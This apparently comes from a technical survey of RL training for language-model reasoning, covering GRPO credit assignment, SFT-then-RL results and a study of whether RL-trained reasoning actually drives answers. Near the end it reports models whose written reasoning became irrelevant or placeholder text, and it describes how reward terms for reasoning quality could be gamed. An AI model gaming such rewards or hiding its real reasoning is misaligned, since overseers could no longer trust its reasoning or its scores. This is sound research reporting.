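The true advantages add up to −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value. GRPO gives this total to each of the three steps before dividing by the standard deviation, so the best step gets the same penalty as the step that ruined the solution.

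Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the result. Developers could estimate the values in the table by sampling many continuations from each point, but that multiplies the compute needed for every rollout.

### Noisy credit

The last column of the table looks unfair, but it shows a single rollout. Over many rollouts the unfairness averages out.

After the model notices the overlap, three in four rollouts end correctly. That step gets a credit of +0.75 in each correct rollout and −0.25 in each incorrect one, so its average credit is 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is its true advantage. After only the routine counting step, one in four rollouts ends correctly, so that step's average credit is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, which is also its true advantage.

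The third step, subtracting the 10, always leads to a wrong answer, so it always gets −0.25, although its true advantage is −0.75. Suppose the model's only alternative is to add the 10, which it does three times in four and which always gets +0.75. The average credit at that step is then 0.5. Because the two probabilities must sum to 1, training can't make both options more likely, and only credit above or below the average changes the balance between them. Measured from 0.5, subtracting gets −0.75 and adding gets +0.25, which are their true advantages.

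In this sense, the plain policy gradient, which multiplies each token's gradient by the final reward, is correct on average, because its expected direction is the one that increases the average final reward fastest. Subtracting the group mean multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which shrinks it slightly without changing its direction. GRPO's other adjustments change the direction somewhat, as the arcsine result shows. Still, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions GRPO's success rate settles above the reference model's.

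Averaging out the noise in a step's credit takes many samples. The routine counting step has a true credit of 0, but each rollout gives it +0.75 or −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.433. Estimating its average credit with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 75 rollouts that contain the step, and a standard error of 0.005 takes about 7,500. In a solution with hundreds of steps, most steps probably change the value only a little, so the noise can easily be much larger than the effect. A model also rarely writes the same step twice in the same context, so in practice the averaging has to happen across similar steps in different solutions, through the parameters they share.

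Larger groups help with part of this. Zhou and colleagues prove that as the group grows, GRPO becomes equivalent to an algorithm with access to the true value function. But a group mean can only estimate the value at the start of a solution, so in the example it stays at 0.25 even after the model has noticed the overlap and its chance of success has risen to 0.75.

The noise should matter more as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports typical lengths from about 500 tokens for grade-school problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Trajectories in which a model uses tools over many turns can exceed 100,000 tokens. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories.

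Yang and colleagues also split incorrect rollouts into steps and had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the first error in each. More than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step, though they give the share as over 70% elsewhere in the paper. These locations depend on Gemini's judgment, and a first error isn't always the step that lowers the value most. But if the locations are roughly right, then in most failed rollouts at least 50 acceptable steps get the same negative advantage as the mistake. Yang and colleagues suspect that this indiscriminate penalty contributes to RL-trained models' tendency to write at excessive length and abandon lines of thought too early. To try to avoid the penalty, they train the model on corrections to single wrong steps before RL.

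Good steps recover from this penalty only if they also appear in successful rollouts. On the problems where over 80% of groups had no successful rollout, the good steps in those groups received neither penalty nor credit, because all the advantages were 0.

### An indifferent reward

If developers had unlimited samples and knew every step's true advantage, training would be faster but would still reward some bad reasoning, because value measures only the chance of a correct final answer.

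In the solution with the two miscounts, suppose the model has already written that there are 45 multiples of 2 and is going to forget the overlap. If it now correctly counts 20 multiples of 5, it will get 100 − 45 − 20 = 35, which is wrong. If it miscounts them as 15, it will get 40, the correct answer. The miscount therefore has a positive true advantage, and a perfect credit-assignment method would make it more likely in that position and the correct count less likely.

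More samples therefore don't solve this problem. They make the estimate of each step's contribution to the final reward more accurate, but in this case an unsound step does contribute positively. Solving the problem requires other information about whether the step is sound.

How much this matters depends on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes the optimistic case. It assumes that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to lead to a correct answer, and proves that the expected GRPO advantage of correct reasoning is then positive. The argument is short. Let a share s of the rollouts be sound, and let sound rollouts succeed with probability α and unsound ones with probability β. Before normalization, the average advantage of a sound rollout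 is

(1 − s) × (α − β)

With s = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, sound rollouts get +0.3 on average and unsound rollouts get −0.3. So the reward can favor sound reasoning even though it depends only on the outcome.

The assumption is plausible for many mathematics problems, since it is hard to reach a long numerical answer by accident. But β is an average over all kinds of unsound reasoning, and a particular shortcut may succeed much more often. If guessing the pattern from a few small cases gives the right answer 95% of the time, and a careful derivation only 90% because of arithmetic errors, then outcome-only RL favors the guess. The pressure toward sound reasoning also disappears when α and β are close, as on problems with easily guessed answers. And once every rollout in a group reaches the correct answer, the advantages are all 0, even if some of the rollouts used unsound reasoning.

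### Why final scores can be enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final results alone doesn't take far more data than learning from judgments of intermediate steps. The need for far more data is the usual argument for judging those steps, which is called process supervision. Their theorem concerns noisy credit and compares two datasets containing the same trajectories, one with a reward for each of the H steps and the other with only the total reward for each trajectory.

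The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.
- The trajectories come from a fixed policy that collected them in advance, which makes this offline RL.
- The learner has a list of N candidate functions for the step rewards, and the true function is on it.
- The data cover the situations that matter. For any policy the learner might end up with, no combination of a situation and a choice is more than C times as common under that policy as in the data.

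The learner picks the candidate whose step rewards, added up over each trajectory, best fit the observed totals by least squares. Let J(π) be the true average total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average according to the fitted step rewards. With n trajectories, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem guarantees that

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

The learner can then use the fitted function to fill in the missing step rewards and run any offline algorithm that needs them. For a fixed error, the number of trajectories in this bound grows with the cube of H rather than exponentially, so trajectories twice as long require up to eight times as many.

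The fourth assumption is surprising because it requires coverage only of single steps, not of whole trajectories. Suppose there are 20 steps with two choices each, the choices in the data are random, and the target policy always makes the same choice at each given step. Each of its choices is only twice as common under the policy as in the data, so C is 2. But its whole trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common. An argument that compared whole trajectories would have to use the larger ratio.

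The proof has to rule out errors that cancel in the data but not under the new policy. For example, the fitted function might assign too much reward to the first half of a trajectory and too little to the second, and still get the total right. In the theorem's setting, what happens after a trajectory reaches a situation doesn't depend on how it got there. So if many trajectories in the data passed through the same situation, and the error accumulated before it varied a lot between them, the error afterwards would vary independently and couldn't compensate. The totals would then fit badly. Since they fit well, the error before each common situation must be nearly constant across trajectories, and so must the error after it.

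Situations where this fails must be rare in the data, and they are at most C times as common under the new policy as in the data, so most of the new policy's trajectories avoid them. Jia and colleagues go through such a trajectory layer by layer and show that its total error stays small.

The guarantee applies only to total reward, though, so a fitted function can assign the wrong credit to individual steps. If it moves 0.3 of reward from every trajectory's second step to its first, it still predicts every total perfectly and ranks policies correctly, but it would mislead anyone who used it to find out which step was good.

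### What the theorem leaves untouched

The fourth assumption is doubtful for language models. In the 20-step example, C stays at 2 only if different trajectories can reach the same situation. A language model's situation is everything it has written so far, so two trajectories that differ at one step can never reach the same situation later. Covering the situations at the last step therefore means covering whole trajectories, and C is again about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their analysis to token-level training on human preferences.

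Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, treats texts with the same meaning as the same situation, but this does not restore coverage in Emadi's model. When different situations keep merging into the same ones, the final outcome carries less and less information about which early step the language model took. The number of samples needed to judge a step in Emadi's model grows exponentially with the number of steps after it. Emadi places this model outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage gets exponentially worse with length.

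Treating success as a sum over steps is another weak point, because one bad step can spoil a whole proof or long calculation, which makes success closer to a product. In Emadi's example, a 100-step process with 99% accuracy at each step gets 99 steps right on average but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when success requires every step to be right, learning from outcomes can take on the order of 2 to the power H trajectories, where H is the number of steps, even with good coverage of single steps. With two choices at each of 20 steps and random data, only about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and all the others are labeled 0. Labels on the steps would reveal the right choices after a handful of trajectories. This is a worst case, though, and a policy that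 already gets each of the 20 steps right 95% of the time would succeed on 36% of its attempts.

Even when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, learning from outcomes alone can require many more trajectories. Ren and Xie show that, over H steps, the number needed in the worst case grows as H⁴ with outcomes alone, while the known lower bound with step rewards grows as H³. For 100 steps, the extra factor is 100. Their hard example has deterministic transitions and only two choices per step, so the increase comes purely from compressing the step rewards into one number.

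GRPO also collects new rollouts as it learns, while the theorem is about a fixed dataset. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the polynomial result to online learning under a related coverage condition. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters when learning from outcomes, and only polynomially when learning from step rewards.

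Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the outcomes. That may be true where their assumptions hold. But their theorem shows only that a suitable algorithm could extract the information, and it doesn't establish that GRPO, which never fits a function for the step rewards, does so.

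None of these results addresses the problem that a correct final answer earns the same reward whether or not the steps were right. Jia and colleagues say one attraction of process supervision is that it can correct a model that makes a mistake midway and still reaches the right answer. Their theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward. For the solution with 45 and 15, labels that marked both counts as wrong would not add up to its reward of 1, and fitting step rewards to the totals would not steer a learner toward those labels.

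## How the fine-tuned starting point steers the reinforcement learning

GRPO can make a solution more likely only if the policy samples it. At the start of RL the policy is the fine-tuned model, so SFT determines how often the first rollouts succeed and which approaches they try. Suppose every SFT example on counting problems adds and subtracts counts of multiples. To count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, it is quicker to use last digits. These numbers end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so there are four in every ten and 40 in all. If the fine-tuned model never samples a solution that uses last digits, RL cannot reward that method.

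### Same score, different prospects

A model's pass@1 doesn't show how much RL can improve it. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50% on 100 problems. Model A always solves the same 50 and never solves the others. Model B solves each problem half the time. With eight attempts per problem, A still solves 50%, while B solves 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 99.6%.

In GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, every group from A is all right or all wrong, so RL gets no signal from A. About 99% of B's groups contain both right and wrong answers, so RL could plausibly bring B close to 100% accuracy. Real models fall somewhere between the two.

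Pass@k for large k measures this difference. To estimate it, evaluators usually sample n attempts, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then, for each problem,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 is 78%.

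### When more fine-tuning leaves less to reinforce

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether the model with the best SFT score is also the best one to start RL from. They fine-tuned and evaluated hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. In some experiments they varied the number of examples and how many times the model trained on them. In others they kept the training the same but used the shortest examples, the longest, or a random selection. They then ran GRPO and measured pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

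Eight passes over the same examples produced a better SFT model than two passes, but a visibly worse one after RL. With Qwen3-4B, more SFT lowered the final score even though it had raised the score before RL well above the base model's. Training on the shortest examples also raised scores quickly during SFT, but led to significantly lower scores after RL than training on a random selection. Kang and colleagues point out that short examples are closer to what the model already writes.

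Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that repeating examples can help more than adding new ones, but developers who plan to run RL should probably stop fine-tuning earlier than those who don't.

Kang and colleagues also looked for better predictors of the score after RL. They tested pass@64 and the model's loss on held-out reasoning examples, which eventually rises sharply when a model overfits. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the score after RL, where 1 means that the predictor puts the models in exactly the right order.

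| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

So pass@1 is a fair predictor of performance after RL, and pass@64 is a much better one, at least for these two models in mathematics. The team left Qwen3 out of the correlations because its scores after RL were nearly the same regardless of the SFT it had received.

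### Changing the loss to prepare for RL

A developer can also keep the examples and change how SFT learns from them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, first compared existing variants of the SFT loss on logic puzzles, with the same RL after each. The variants' ranking often changed after RL. For Qwen3-1.7B, the variant that trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability had the best score before RL and the worst afterward. Pass@k at large k didn't always predict the ranking after RL either, so Kang and colleagues' predictor may work less well when the loss changes.

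Zhang and colleagues blame the difference between the solutions in the SFT data and those the model writes during RL. A strong teacher might begin the counting problem by saying that the answer is Euler's totient function of 100, then compute 100 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 40. A small model can learn to begin this way but still rarely produce the formula that has to come next, so its rollouts would open like the teacher's and then fail.

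Their method, PEAR, gives a token less weight in the SFT loss if the model is unlikely to write what follows it in the example. The weight on token t is

Gₜ = γ^(T − t) × the product, over all later tokens j, of P_model(yⱼ) / P_teacher(yⱼ)

where T is the length of the solution and γ is 0.999. If the teacher gave the next two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model gives them 0.1 and 0.2, those two tokens multiply the weight by 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03. In practice Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio, so that one later token can lower the weight by at most about 8% or raise it by at most 35%.

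They fine-tuned models on about 100,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, with and without PEAR, then ran the same GRPO recipe on each. On mathematics, PEAR raised the average pass@1 after RL from 28% to 33% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. Taking later tokens into account seems to matter, because weighting each token only by its own ratio lowered the average for Qwen3-8B to 30%.

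The gain was far larger, from 14% to 39%, for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. The paper's headline result, a rise in pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 5% to 35%, also comes from this model. But on AIME 2024, the model scored 1% after ordinary SFT followed by GRPO and 14% with PEAR, while DeepSeek had reported 28.9% for the same model without any of this training. The evaluations may differ in details like the length limit, but much of PEAR's gain seems to come from avoiding damage that the ordinary training did to the model.

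On a second set of puzzles, different from those used in SFT, replacing ordinary SFT with PEAR raised the post-RL score from 13.1% to 38.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 53.3% to 61.7% for Qwen3-8B. RL without SFT reached only 2.8% and 15.0%, so even ordinary SFT was a far better start than none.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, changed the target instead of the weights. In ordinary SFT, the target at each position is a probability of 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token. Zhao and colleagues worry that this wipes out alternatives that RL could have explored. Their target is the base model's own distribution with a constant β added to the score of the example's token. If the base model gave that token probability p, the target is

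e^β × p / (1 + (e^β − 1) × p)

Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.3 and "=" a probability of 0.6, and the training example has "+". With β = 2, the target for "+" is 0.76 and the target for "=" is 0.21. As β grows, the target approaches that of ordinary SFT.

The experiments used 10,000 examples for SFT and another 10,000 problems for GRPO. After RL, the average score over six mathematics and coding benchmarks was 59.55% with GIFT and 55.06% with ordinary SFT on Qwen2.5-7B, and 39.07% and 34.12% on Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary SFT alone had scored 55.22% on Qwen and 33.98% on Llama, so RL added essentially nothing to it in this setup.

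Before RL, the two versions of Qwen had nearly the same pass@1 on mathematics, 46.1% with GIFT and 46.6% without, but pass@8 was higher with GIFT, at 63.2% compared with 58.0%. This is a milder version of the difference between models A and B, and the version with the broader range did better after RL. On Llama, however, pass@8 differed by less than a point before RL, so breadth measured by pass@8 doesn't explain the gain there.

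The size of these gains is a little puzzling, because Zhao and colleagues set β to 20 for Qwen. At that value, a token with a base-model probability of one in ten million still gets a target probability of 98%. GIFT therefore differs from ordinary SFT almost only at tokens with a near-zero probability under the base model. The biggest improvement, from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, is also only three problems out of 30. The evidence for PEAR is more convincing than the evidence for GIFT, because PEAR helped on more models and tasks.

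### Does RL add abilities?

If RL reinforces only what the model already samples, the trained model may never solve a problem that the starting model couldn't have solved with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RL at different numbers of attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

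The mathematics comparisons started from base models without SFT. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepCoder-14B, a coding model whose developers had applied RL to one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so the pattern isn't limited to models that skip SFT.

In one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. RL seems to have made the model favor its more common solutions and produce fewer of the rare ones, which were sometimes the only way to solve a problem. Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only a little of the lost range.

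DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) that Yue and colleagues tested. They think SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while RL makes it more reliable at using the ones it already has.

The base model may have solved some problems by guessing, since it had many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. So guessing probably doesn't explain the result, though these samples are small. Part of their evidence that the base model could already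 have written the RL model's solutions also comes from a small sample of just two AIME problems.

The main reply is that the RL runs were too short. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more RL could take a model beyond its starting point. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues count longer, carefully controlled training among the reasons for optimism.

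Newer results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B, where RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through RL on grade-school problems and found no such loss. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, though the second gain is only three of 128 problems.

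Bangera and Gupta still think that RL only sharpened the model. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activations. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, so RL apparently didn't give the model a clearer internal representation of mistakes. This is weak evidence about new abilities in general, because a model could learn a new way to solve a problem without getting better at representing arithmetic mistakes.

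Cai and colleagues did move the boundary. In each of three rounds, they took 256 samples per problem to find out what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, and then ran GRPO. Over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the teacher's solutions brought in new material, but it suggests that a very small amount of well-chosen SFT can give RL a good deal more to reinforce.

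Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in a strict sense no solution is absent from the base model. In the earlier 20-step problem, a model that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts. If RL on easier problems produced that improvement, the model would now often solve a problem that was practically impossible for it before, even though every step was already familiar. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a study of one RL-trained model on hard competition problems, takes a related view and attributes RL's contribution to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

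The evidence mostly favors Yue and colleagues' view for RL runs of ordinary length on models of up to 32 billion parameters. It is much less informative about the far longer runs that leading companies can afford.

### Blending the two stages

When every rollout fails, GRPO learns nothing, but a worked solution to the same problem may be sitting in the SFT data. Several teams have therefore tried to combine imitation and RL in a single stage. Five of these methods have become standard points of comparison:

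- **LUFFY** puts expert solutions into the GRPO groups alongside the model's own rollouts. It replaces each expert token's probability π with π/(π + λ), which rises fastest when π is small, so that the model also learns from expert tokens it would rarely write.
- **ReLIFT** alternates between the stages. It runs RL, collects the problems the model keeps failing, fine-tunes on expert solutions to those, and goes back to RL.
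- **SRFT** adds an SFT loss and an RL loss together in every batch and adjusts the balance according to how uncertain the model is.
- **Prefix-RFT** gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
- **HPT** uses SFT on a problem when all the rollouts fail and GRPO otherwise.

Developers of mixed-policy methods reported better results than SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, April 2026) showed that the comparison was unfair, largely because of two software bugs.

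### Two bugs in the baseline

A batch of long solutions often doesn't fit into a GPU's memory, so training software splits it into smaller micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and then updates the model once. To save more memory, it can also keep the optimizer, which computes the update, on the computer's main processor. In this mode, the widely used library DeepSpeed copied over only the gradients from the first micro-batch and silently dropped the rest. With eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the batch had no effect. The bug had been in DeepSpeed since September 2024.

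The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss. It computed an average for each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one batch had 1,000 tokens and another 9,000, each token in the first counted nine times as much as a token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and repeated SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The buggy version's mean score across five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro was 48.3%. Fixing only the averaging bug raised it to 49.1%, fixing only the optimizer bug to 53.4%, and fixing both to 54.0%. A separate framework with neither bug scored 53.8%, which is good evidence that the team had found the cause.

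The optimizer bug hurt only the baselines, because the blended methods ran on the verl framework, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. Early versions of verl did average the loss wrongly, though, and Limozin and colleagues corrected this when they reran LUFFY and ReLIFT. LUFFY used OpenRLHF for its SFT baseline, and Prefix-RFT took its baseline from LUFFY. ReLIFT used another affected framework, though its exact settings are unreleased, and HPT doesn't describe its SFT setup. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a learning rate one-tenth of the others'. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline and switched it to the usual settings, its average rose from 48.3% to 53.8%.

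They then ran the corrected SFT, followed by 500 steps of GRPO. The mathematics averages below cover six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama, so they aren't comparable with the 54.0% above. The scores outside mathematics are averages over two science tests and MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, outside mathematics (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics (%) | Who ran it |
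|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 | Limozin and colleagues |
| SFT, then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 | Limozin and colleagues |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 | Limozin and colleagues |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 | Limozin and colleagues |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 | Its developers |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 | Its developers |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 | Its developers |

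On mathematics, two-stage training (SFT, then RL) beat the best method that blends the two by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 points on Llama. On Llama, even SFT alone beat all five blended methods. Outside mathematics, the blended method SRFT still scored higher than two-stage training, 62.5% to 59.9%.

Most of the scores for the rival methods are the ones their developers reported, and those for Llama were obtained with a simpler prompt. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each. LUFFY scored lower in their rerun than the 50.1% its developers reported, but the corrected SFT beats both scores with 52.2%.

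The training curves suggest why the order of the stages matters so much. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of its training problems at the start of RL. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never got above 30% in 500 steps, because most rollouts failed and left RL little to reinforce. A good start also reduces the computation RL needs. With only 50 RL steps and a higher learning rate, Qwen reached 55.6% on mathematics, and the whole pipeline used a little over half of LUFFY's computation.

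Blending may still be useful in other conditions. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, LUFFY (56.7%) and ReLIFT (56.3%) scored slightly higher than ordinary SFT followed by RL (55.1%). That SFT stage made six passes over 10,000 examples, which may be the kind of repetition that Kang and colleagues found harmful to later RL. Limozin and colleagues also note that none of the five teams reported applying their method to a model that had already undergone proper SFT, so it is not yet known whether blending would improve such a model.

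## Whether correct answers come with sound reasoning

Even when a model's answer is correct, its reasoning may contain wrong steps, the answer may not depend on the reasoning, or a reader may be unable to use the reasoning to check the answer.

A solution can have one of these failings without the others. One example is the problem of counting the numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The solution that counts 45 multiples of 2 and 15 multiples of 5 has wrong steps, but its answer of 40 follows from them, and a reader can quickly find the mistakes. Another model might write only that it will count the multiples and allow for the overlap, then answer 40. That contains no false statements but gives a reader nothing to check. A third model might reach 40 as soon as it processes the question, then write a complete, correct derivation that had no influence on the answer. Outcome-only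 RL rewards all three attempts equally.

### Measuring dependence and checkability

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (Stanford, April 2026) measured how RL affects whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning and whether readers can use that reasoning to check the answers.

To measure dependence, the team cuts the reasoning off after k tokens and makes the model answer immediately. Let pₖ be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and let p_T be the probability after all T tokens of reasoning. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between the two:

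CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(Bernoulli(pₖ) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T))

Bernoulli(p) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability p. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens about the counting problem. If its probability of answering 40 is 0.1 at every cut in the first 80 tokens and 0.9 after that, each early cut contributes 0.53, and the CIR is 0.8 × 0.53, or about 0.42. If the probability starts at 0.85 and rises gradually to 0.9, the CIR is below 0.005, because the probability was already close to its final value before the model wrote anything.

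CIR can underrate reasoning that includes a lot of checking. If the model works out the answer, 40, in the first 20 tokens and uses the other 80 to check it, the CIR is only about 0.11, even though the answer depended completely on those 20 tokens. Checking probably isn't the main reason for the low scores in the Stanford study, since reasoning with low CIR was generally short.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini. The team deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then derives an answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing and the matching answers can be wrong, so a low average is more informative than a high one. Results were nearly the same with GPT-4.1-mini as the second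 model.

Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct. The solution with 45 and 15 could score well on both.

### Forty tasks before and after RL

The Stanford team chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and exercises, and ran GRPO separately on each. Most of the results concern Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Each run used 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

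RL lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Each measure rose or held steady on more than half the tasks, so RL doesn't generally ruin reasoning, but it doesn't reliably improve it either. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Scores that started low usually stayed low.

On some tasks, the model seems to have learned to answer without relying on its written reasoning. In an exercise on transforming matrices, for example, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. In a more extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, and by the end its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

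To test this explanation, the team repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. This is the study's most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on how well CIR measures dependence. The written reasoning on the low-scoring tasks wasn't helping the model, and the reward didn't otherwise encourage it.

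CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the same training raised accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, but still raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. That fits the explanation, since a 3-billion-parameter model can't solve many such problems without working through them.

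### Repairing the loss with examples or rewards

The Stanford team also tried a small amount of SFT before RL. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near 0, including small sudokus and matrix rotations, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write solutions as if explaining them to a student. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning without the final answers, then ran RL as before. The scores below are approximate averages at the end of RL.

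| Example solutions used for SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The extra accuracy suggests that the model could use this kind of reasoning but rarely produced it unprompted, so RL had little of it to reinforce. Part of the rise in SR may reflect the examples' teaching style, but that wouldn't explain the rise in CIR or accuracy.

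The other repair needs no example solutions. The team added a term to the reward for each rollout:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR, or reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

Setting α or β to 1 raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Rewarding one measure generally also improved the other. To reduce computation, the team estimated CIR from ten cuts per rollout instead of one at every token.

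Any such reward is open to reward hacking. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the reader no longer needs the question itself. The team therefore scored the trained models with a stricter version of SR that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and the models still showed an improvement. A model could also, in principle, raise its CIR by learning to answer badly when its reasoning is cut short. But SR rose at the same time, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain in CIR.

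The added rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks the model could hardly solve, because they carry no information about how to solve the task. They also don't favor true steps over false ones, so a clearly stated miscount that determines the answer can receive as much reward as a correct count.

### Two tasks with a single best solution

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, generated problems that each had exactly one best solution, so they could check more than a final number. In their scheduling task, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a list. The standard method sorts the activities by finish time, then takes each one in order unless it overlaps with one already chosen. In their other task, the model looks for the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. For 7, 2, 4, 9, it is 2, 4, 9, with a length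 of 3.

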